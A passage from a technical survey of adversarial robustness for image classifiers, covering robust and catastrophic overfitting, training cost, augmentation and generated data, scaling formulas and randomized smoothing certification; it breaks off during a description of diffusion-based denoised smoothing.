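Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks become less robust on new images if training continues too long, an effect they called robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can usually memorise the training set without getting worse on new images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy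 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation*, a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) withstood attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images is always below 10 points.

The simplest remedy is early stopping: measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that score highest. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping raised the robust accuracy of Mądry's original method to match that of TRADES, whose published result also came from an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

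The two methods still differ. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) compared them on a small network, using early stopping for both and testing with AutoAttack. TRADES had higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training (48.84% against 45.83%) but lower clean accuracy (82.85% against 84.16%). Both papers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test set, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic. Using a separate validation set avoids this.

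Rice's group also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, and two kinds of data augmentation. None of these alone did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, which is one reason researchers turned to larger training sets.

Early stopping ends training before the model has learned all it could. In the weight-perturbation experiments, the early-stopped model withstood attacks on only about 60% of its training images. Two other remedies let training continue.

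Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it for predictions. Bartoldson and colleagues keep 99.5% of the old average at each update and add 0.5% of the current weights, so the average covers roughly the last 200 steps. This evens out fluctuations between steps and tends to produce weights in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It needs memory for a second copy of the weights but almost no extra computation.

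Adversarial weight perturbation aims for such a region directly, by attacking the weights as well as the images:

1. Attack the batch of images with PGD as usual.
2. Change the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked batch. The change in each layer may be at most a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights.
3. Compute the training gradient at these worsened weights.
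4. Undo the change from step 2, and apply the gradient to the original weights.

One gradient step on the weights is enough in step 2, so the method adds little computation. The case for it is correlational. Models whose loss was flatter with respect to the weights had a smaller gap between training and test robustness, both during training and across several methods. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) also observes that many remedies for robust overfitting lead to flatter regions of the loss. But flatness isn't sufficient for robustness. The early-stopped model had the flattest loss and the smallest gap, yet other models had higher robust accuracy on test images because they had learned more from the training set.

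### Training cost

An ordinary training step makes a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes gradients and costs about twice as much. That adds up to the equivalent of three forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 for a TRADES step with a ten-step attack, which makes it about nine times as expensive:

- The ten attack steps cost 20. Each needs a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass, because the attack uses gradients for the pixels only.
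- Predictions on the clean images, for the attack to compare against, cost 1.
- The final loss and weight update cost 6, because they involve both the clean and the attacked images.

By the same count, Mądry's version needs about 23, nearly eight times as many as an ordinary step. The trained model runs as fast as any other model of its size, so only training takes more computation.

The factor of nine applies to training that already takes a lot of computation, because robust models benefit from bigger networks and more data. The best model by Bartoldson and colleagues took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train, for images of 32 by 32 pixels. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. They estimated that matching human performance on attacked images with the same methods would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Such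 a long extrapolation is uncertain, but it suggests that more computing power alone won't bring models to human performance.

### Single-step training and its collapse

The obvious way to save computation is to use fewer attack steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter went back to a single step in *Fast is better than free* (2020), so an epoch takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. They started from a random change within the budget, took one step slightly larger than the budget, and clipped the result to fit the budget. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. Every run used the same general techniques for speeding up training.

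| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues described single-step training as just as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with Mądry's original model, which reached 45.8% robust accuracy after 80 hours of training. But in their own faster setup, seven-step PGD training scored almost five points higher than single-step training.

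The two rows with 0.00% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy collapses suddenly during training, whereas in robust overfitting it declines gradually. A one-step attack from the original image produces a very restricted set of altered images, and the network can learn to handle only those. It then withstands the attack used in training but fails against PGD. Both collapsed models scored above 85% on clean images, so a developer can't detect the problem from clean accuracy and has to test with a multi-step attack during training.

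Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the model to more varied attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, concluded that variety isn't crucial. They argue that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and that a single gradient step is more accurate over a shorter distance. This would explain their finding that the collapse returns at larger budgets.

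*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit to recovery. In its experiments, training without a random start collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time after a few batches of PGD training, while training with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Recovery explains how a collapse ends, so this account is compatible with the earlier one about what makes a collapse less likely. Both imply that a random start offers limited protection, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

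Later methods try to keep the single step accurate throughout training. GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises differences between the gradients at the clean and altered images. N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and drops the final clipping. Other methods start from a perturbation produced by a second network or in earlier epochs. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods and says they still don't adequately explain the collapse.

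### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects a model against the changes it trains on. A model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 4/255, because the first set includes the second, but it may not withstand changes of up to 12/255. Mądry's digit classifier, trained against changes of up to 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit. A developer can train for a larger limit, but clean accuracy falls further. In tests by Mahdi and colleagues, TRADES had 82.85% clean and 48.84% robust accuracy when both training and testing used 8/255. When both used 12/255, it had 73.35% and 32.77%.

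Changing the norm creates a different problem, because neither set of allowed changes contains the other. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 levels, while an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows only 8. But changing every colour value by 8 levels far exceeds the l2 budget.

Training against l-infinity attacks gives some protection against l2 attacks, but less than training against l2 attacks directly. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on l-infinity attacks at 8/255 and measured 57.0% accuracy under l2 AutoAttack at 0.5. Mahdi and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same type of network trained with TRADES on l2 attacks. The training recipes differed, so the 12-point gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost by training on l-infinity instead of l2 attacks.

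Training on both norms raises accuracy on one and lowers it on the other. When Wang's group averaged the two losses, l2 accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.3%, and l-infinity accuracy fell from 44.4% to 39.5%.

Rotations, shifts and deformations lie outside any such budget. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many colour values by far more than 8/255, although people see the same picture. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude these changes. The min-max objective can cover them in principle, since it works with any set of allowed changes, but the developer has to specify the set in advance and find an attack that searches it well.

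Adversarial training also leaves a gap in robustness to common corruptions such as heavy blur. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that a model's accuracy on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.0% to 69.6% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version lost fewer points to the corruptions (15 instead of 19), but its accuracy on corrupted images was still lower because it started from a lower clean accuracy.

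### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent variants keep the min-max objective but change which attacked images they train on, how many copies of the model they train, or which weights they update. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255. Training recipes differ between papers, so each variant is comparable only with its own paper's baseline.

| Source | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
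|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdi and colleagues | TRADES (baseline) | 82.85% | 48.84% |
| | TRADES with MemLoss | 83.08% | 49.79% |
| *Generalist++* | Standard adversarial training (baseline) | 84.32% | 44.37% |
| | Two learners: clean, l-infinity | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| | Three learners: clean, l-infinity, l2 | 88.03% | 43.23% |
| Wang, Ding and Wang | All weights trained (baseline) | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| | LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% |
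| | Sparse fine-tuning | 82.55% | 41.61% |

MemLoss reuses attacked images from the previous epoch, which other methods throw away. Mahdi and colleagues observed that a model can become vulnerable again to old attacks while it adapts to new ones, so they added a second penalty to TRADES that compares the model's predictions on the clean image with those on the saved attacked image. This penalty has more weight when the model gives the correct class a low probability on the saved image. Robust accuracy rose by about one point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, both clean and robust accuracy rose by more than two points. The method requires storage for the saved images and some extra computation to process them, but no additional attack steps.

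*Generalist++* splits training among several copies of the same network. One copy trains on clean images and another on l-infinity attacks. The three-copy version adds one trained on l2 attacks. A global model holds a running average of the copies' weights, and late in training the copies periodically restart from that average. Only the global model makes predictions, so the final model is no larger than an ordinary network.

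The two-copy version gained almost five points of clean accuracy without losing robustness, although some of the gain may come from the weight averaging itself. The three-copy version raised l2 accuracy from 57.0% to 63.4% but lowered l-infinity accuracy by about one point. The improvements on ImageNet were much smaller, at most two points on clean images or under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy rose by less than half a point on the larger of the two networks tested. The paper's "union" score is the average of the l-infinity and l2 results. It overstates protection against an attacker who can choose either norm, because the share of images that withstand both attacks can't exceed the lower of the two figures.

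All the models in the table score well below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with a much larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them generated. Mahdi and colleagues leave open how their method performs with larger networks and generated data. A gain of one or two points on a small network may not hold at that scale.

Sparse fine-tuning reduces the memory needed for adversarial training of large pretrained models. Wang, Ding and Wang started with a vision transformer of 85 million weights, pretrained on ordinary images. They ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, and the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total. They then trained only 3.1 million of these high-gradient weights and froze the rest of the model. LoRA, the usual way to save memory in fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains small added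 matrices. It used more trainable weights here and did worse on both measures.

The choice of weights matters. When the researchers chose the 5% by gradients on clean images, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 25.4%, compared with 44.4% when they used gradients on attacked images. They interpret the selected weights as the part of the network that makes it robust. The evidence for that is weaker, because setting those weights to zero in a fully trained model also cut clean accuracy from 85% to 30%. The set also changed during training, and by epoch 10 only 56% of the original selection still ranked in the top 5%.

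On this model, sparse fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by half a point compared with training all the weights. On two other transformers, it lowered clean accuracy by about five points and robust accuracy by two to three points. Peak memory fell by 15%, from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes. Training time stayed the same, at just under five hours, because each step still runs the full attack and computes gradients for the whole network.

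## Data augmentation and generated data

Adversarially trained models do far better on their training images than on new ones, which suggests that they need more data. Data augmentation enlarges the training set with altered or artificial examples, but its effect depends on the method and on how the model is trained. In ordinary training, random crops, masks and blends can improve a model's accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs, but they give almost no protection against an attacker. In adversarial training, the same transformations can add about three points of robust accuracy, and images from a generative model can add ten.

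### Crops, masks and blends

The most common augmentations are random cropping and flipping. For CIFAR-10, the training program pads each image by 4 pixels on every side, cuts out a random window of the original size and flips some of the results left to right. The label stays the same, so the model learns to ignore small shifts and mirroring.

Cutout, from *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), blanks out a random square patch of a training image, which stops the model from relying on one part of an object. It adds almost no training time because it can run while the images load. CutMix fills the patch with a piece of another image instead.

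Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two whole images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and the images show a cat and a dog, the target label is 70% cat and 30% dog. This encourages predictions that change steadily between examples. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered a Wide ResNet's error on clean images from 3.8% to 2.7%.

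Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combine many mild transformations. For each training image, the method works as follows.

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Run the image through each chain, and blend the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the outcome with the original image, so that it doesn't drift too far from it.
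4. Make a second version in the same way.
5. Train on the original image and its label, with a penalty if the model's predictions differ between the original and the two versions.

The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their mean.

### Tests with common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for image damage that is not chosen to fool the model. Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The error rate of modern classifiers rises from 22% on clean photographs to 64% on corrupted ones. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The AugMix paper compares several training methods on CIFAR-10-C, and the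 table gives averages over four networks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Cutout | 95.1% | 69.8% |
| CutMix | 95.0% | 69.7% |
| Mixup | 94.8% | 76.5% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 72.8% |

AugMix more than halved the errors on corrupted images without lowering clean accuracy. Cutout and CutMix slightly improved clean accuracy but did slightly worse than crops and flips on corrupted images.

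Much of AugMix's advantage comes from variety. A network trained on a particular corruption tends to memorise it, and training on some kinds of blur can fail to help with others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore left out every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions. On one network, a single random chain of operations per image raised accuracy on corrupted images from 73.1% to 83.0%, and the full method reached 88.8%. AugMix also made the network less sensitive to fine detail. When the researchers added fine wave patterns to clean images, the standard model's error rate exceeded 80%, while the AugMix model had a much lower error rate.

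### Why an attacker still succeeds

Training on random transformations exposes a model to typical changes, but an attacker searches for the most damaging one. In a linear classifier, the effects of random input changes mostly cancel out, so training on them would almost never include the combination that an attacker finds every time.

Mixup has a similar weakness. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that it is equivalent to ordinary training on slightly transformed examples with added random perturbations that average to zero. These perturbations don't depend on the model, so they aren't chosen to exploit its weak points. Zhang and colleagues reported that mixup makes networks more robust to adversarial examples and measured smaller gradients between training images, which should weaken single-step gradient attacks. But Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues wrote in *Improving Robustness using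 Generated Data* (2021) that they knew of little or no evidence that augmentation could improve robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Standard CIFAR-10 models usually train on random crops and flips, and PGD at 8/255 still fools them on almost every image.

Training a model to resist attacks can also do little for its robustness to corruptions. In the table above, adversarial training gained less than two points on corrupted images and lost 12 points on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found, however, that a defence attackers had already bypassed gave substantial robustness to common perturbations.

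Researchers often use "robustness" for both properties, which can mislead readers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests included random changes of colour and brightness, geometric masks like those in CAPTCHA puzzles, ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic renditions of objects. The study set no limit on the size of a change, but it didn't use the models' gradients to find changes that would fool them.

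The researchers measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had previously got right. This rate fell by 3.16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. However, larger models usually train on larger datasets. After the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5 points. The whole range of dataset sizes therefore accounts for about two points. Careful selection of data may matter more than volume. The model with the lowest rate, 10.3%, had trained on 142 million curated images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better.

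Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so the 10.3% figure is not evidence that the best model withstands about 90% of attacks. Even against their masks, protection was narrow, since networks fine-tuned on masked images learned to handle masks of new shapes but not new colours.

### The same transformations inside adversarial training

Adversarial training can transform each image before attacking it. Even random crops make a large difference to robustness. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal et al., 2021) reports 42.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without augmentation and 53.7% for the same network trained with random crops.

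Stronger transformations seemed to add nothing. Rice and colleagues found Cutout and mixup no better than early stopping, although larger Cutout patches reduced robust overfitting and mixup partly prevented it.

Rebuffi's group found that the transformations do help when training also averages the weights. With averaging, CutMix reached 57.5% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% for crops, and clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.1%. On a much smaller network, CutMix raised robust accuracy by almost two points but lowered clean accuracy by two and a half points.

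Averaging weights works roughly like combining the predictions of models saved at different moments in training. It helps most when those models are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix provides both conditions because it keeps the later models from getting worse. Rebuffi's group compared three models from one training run that had about the same robust accuracy. Of 10,000 test images, each model got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. With crops alone, the later models get worse, and including too many of them lowers the averaged model's robust accuracy.

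Mixup gained less than a point even with weight averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending two images destroys fine local detail that robust models need, whereas CutMix preserves it within each patch.

These gains are now mostly of historical interest. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a million generated images and tried combining them with Cutout, CutMix and three more elaborate augmentation schemes. None gave higher robust accuracy than crops and flips.

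### Why robust learning needs more data

A standard CIFAR-10 classifier already labels about 95% of new images correctly, so extra data can't improve it much. A robust classifier has more room to improve and needs more data to learn the same task.

A linear classifier should give zero weight to inputs that carry no information about the class. If it has 10,000 such inputs, a limited training set might leave each of their weights off by 0.01 in a random direction. When the unmodified inputs are randomly +1 or −1, these errors mostly cancel and typically shift the margin by about 1. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can make every error lower the margin, for a total drop of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10.

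If the informative inputs provide a margin of 4, this classifier is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always wrong under attack. With 16 times as many training examples, the errors in the weights would shrink to a quarter. The attacker could then lower the margin by only 2.5, so the classifier would withstand the attack. Its clean accuracy would barely change, because it was already nearly perfect.

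### Generated images

By 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model had 57.1% robust accuracy when trained only on the original images and 65.9% when also trained on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection. The collection's creators had withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. Gowal and colleagues showed that generated images could replace it.

1. Train a generative model and a standard classifier on the 50,000 original images.
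2. Draw new images from the generative model, and label them with the classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

The best results came from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. A large network trained with its images reached 66.1% robust accuracy.

This is surprising, because the generator learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier. Gowal's group argue that a cropped or masked copy adds little because it stays close to its original, whereas a generated image can add something the training set lacks. The images don't need to be realistic. The group fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the images in each class and sampled a million extremely blurry pictures from it. Training on batches made up of 20% sampled pictures and 80% originals raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage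 points.

Better generated images help much more. Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model and varied the number of images. The results below are for one network under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint |
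|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 45.29% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 53.42% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.77% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.50% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.51% | 64.53% |

With half a million generated images, robust overfitting disappeared and clean accuracy rose by eight points. Using more images helped little, which the researchers attribute to the network's limited size. A larger network trained for longer with 50 million images reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. An epoch takes no longer than before because it still contains 50,000 images, most of them now generated, but producing those images requires extra computation.

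Wang's group measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero is a perfect match. Training on a million generated images gave 57.8% robust accuracy when their FID was 35.5 and 63.4% when it was 1.8.

However, generated images don't fully replace new information. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. The same number of images from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.3%.

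### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further robust accuracy could rise with larger networks and more generated images. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. With few exceptions, each image appeared only once in a training run.

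The researchers then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on test images, which reflects performance on both clean and attacked versions. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where image quality determines the other two values:

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is a floor that neither can lower, although better images can. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

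accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The group's best model had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, drawn mostly from 300 million different generated images. For a model of this size and images with an FID of 1.65, the network term is about 0.06, the data term 0.08 and the floor 0.56. The total of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the 73.71% measured under AutoAttack.

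Most of the remaining loss is therefore the floor. According to the formula, a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited images of the same quality would gain about ten points and reach 84%. Perfect images would add six more, reaching the predicted plateau near 90%. The exact plateau is uncertain, because a more complex formula that the group fitted to all seven levels of image quality has a minimum floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the plateau at about 87%.

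Approaching the plateau would take an enormous amount of compute. At the estimated 10^30 operations needed for human-level performance, the formula implies a network with trillions of weights, trained on tens of trillions of perfect images. No experiment has come close to that scale.

The formula is already useful at ordinary scales. It implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that the 267-million-weight network by Wang and colleagues was too large for its training data. Bartoldson's group used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-weight network on more images. This smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point higher than the larger one, and takes much less computation to run.

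### When the attack changes the picture

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test. To find out which, Bartoldson's group examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean originals.

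On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% worse than they did on the originals. If they had labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave the original label, and classed the other 727 as invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

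The estimate that 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels includes every human mistake. Only 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, are invalid. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The study was small, and its human raters were the researchers themselves. The attacks were designed to fool the model, so the results don't show how people would do against attacks designed to fool people. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau may be partly a coincidence. Still, some attacked images clearly show a different object from the original. In one example, an attack used in training made a horse look like a dog. Adversarial training may teach the model a wrong label in such cases.

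### Work since 2024

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen only slightly since then, to about 75% for the best model on RobustBench. One recent approach uses the diffusion model's internal representations as well as the images it generates. The model computes these representations of an image's content while removing noise from the image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that they are diverse and partially robust. Training a classifier to align its own representations with them consistently improved adversarial training across the settings and datasets tested.

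## Randomized smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing can prove for many inputs, with a small, known chance of error, that no change within a stated l2 radius alters the model's answer. The proof works for networks of any size or design, but the model has to classify very noisy images correctly, and each proof takes thousands of runs of the model.

### The smoothed classifier

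Any classifier f can serve as the base model. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when random noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c )

Here η is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every number in the input. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual settings for σ are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 length of about 14, far more than the 0.5 an attacker is usually allowed.

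Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave little protection, but smoothing also uses noise at prediction time. The attacker then has to change the majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, rather than a single prediction on the exact input they chose. A small change to the input moves those copies very little compared with how widely the noise spreads them.

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind, but their radius was smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee.

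### The theorem

Let p_A be the probability that f predicts the most common class under noise, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change with l2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more cautious version is

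R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

If σ is 0.5 and the base model answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

To prove this, suppose an attacker changes the input by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ too. The proof must bound how far the share of "cat" votes can fall. It assumes only that 90% of f's votes at x are for "cat", so the bound comes from the classifier with that property that loses the most "cat" votes under the shift.

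By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, the worst classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. All the noisy copies that it doesn't call "cat" lie on the side towards which the attacker is moving. The boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, and the attacker's change covers ‖δ‖/σ of them. The share of "cat" votes falls to

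Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 is one standard deviation, so the share of votes for "cat" falls from 90% to about 61%. A change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "cat" can lose its majority. Any other classifier with the same 90% at x gives "cat" at least as large a share after the same change, so "cat" wins everywhere within 0.64 of x.

Because the theorem makes no assumption about f, it applies to networks too large for other proof methods. It is also tight, meaning that for any change to x longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed answer changes. A particular network may be robust well beyond R, but proving that would require more information than the vote shares.

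### Prediction, certification and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to predict a class and another, which takes more computation, to certify it.

1. Add fresh noise to n copies of the input, and run the base model on each.
2. Count the votes for each class, and take the two classes with the most.
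3. Test whether the leader's advantage could be due to chance, allowing a failure probability α, usually 0.001.
4. Return the leader if the test rules out a tie at that level. Otherwise return ABSTAIN.

The probability that the prediction procedure returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. If 100 noisy copies of the input split 60 to 40 between two classes, the procedure abstains, because a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time, which is more than α. If 1,000 copies split 600 to 400, it returns the class with 600 votes.

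Certification also produces a radius.

1. Run the base model on a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a fresh and much larger batch, usually 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise return ABSTAIN.

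The second batch has to be fresh because a class chosen for its high count in one batch will tend to appear more often there than its true probability would predict.

Suppose the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With α = 0.001, the lower bound on the probability of "cat" is about 0.89, and the radius is about 1.23σ. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.61, slightly less than the 0.64 that a true probability of 90% would give.

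Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the true probability were 0.9993, all 10,000 copies would still agree about once in 1,000 trials, since 0.9993 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.001. The bound therefore can't exceed about 0.9993, and the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise the limit only to 3.8σ, and reaching 4σ takes more than 200,000. In practice, a much larger radius requires more noise.

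The certification procedure sometimes abstains even when the theorem would allow a certificate. If "cat" gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 5%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.76σ. The procedure abstains because it bounds only the top class's share, which is below one half.

The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close to decide with the samples taken. Abstention doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be wrong, since a base model can give the same wrong answer for every noisy copy. Using more noisy copies takes more computation but reduces abstention. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

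An attacker can also cause abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change to the input slightly shorter than R may leave the top class with barely more than half the votes. The smoothed classifier's true prediction stays the same, but the sampling procedure will often be unable to confirm it and will abstain. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear margin.

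Certification is much slower than prediction. A prediction based on 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. A certificate based on 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10.

### Making the base model cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base model, but the radius is large only if the model recognises images under heavy noise. A standard model isn't trained on such images. In thousands of dimensions, almost every noisy copy lies at about the same large distance from the original, so clean and noisy images hardly overlap.

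Cohen's group trained the base model on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ they used for smoothing. On ImageNet, their best model for an l2 radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. No other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Other researchers then added adversarial training on the noisy images. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to about 58% with no loss of clean accuracy, but made training much slower.

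Noise training needs a separate model for each σ. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem allows any base model, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as one. But the early denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

Diffusion models are much better denoisers because they learn to recover images from many levels of Gaussian noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without training either. Each vote takes four steps.

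1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the point in the diffusion model's noise schedule that has the same ratio of noise to image, and rescale the noisy image to match.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

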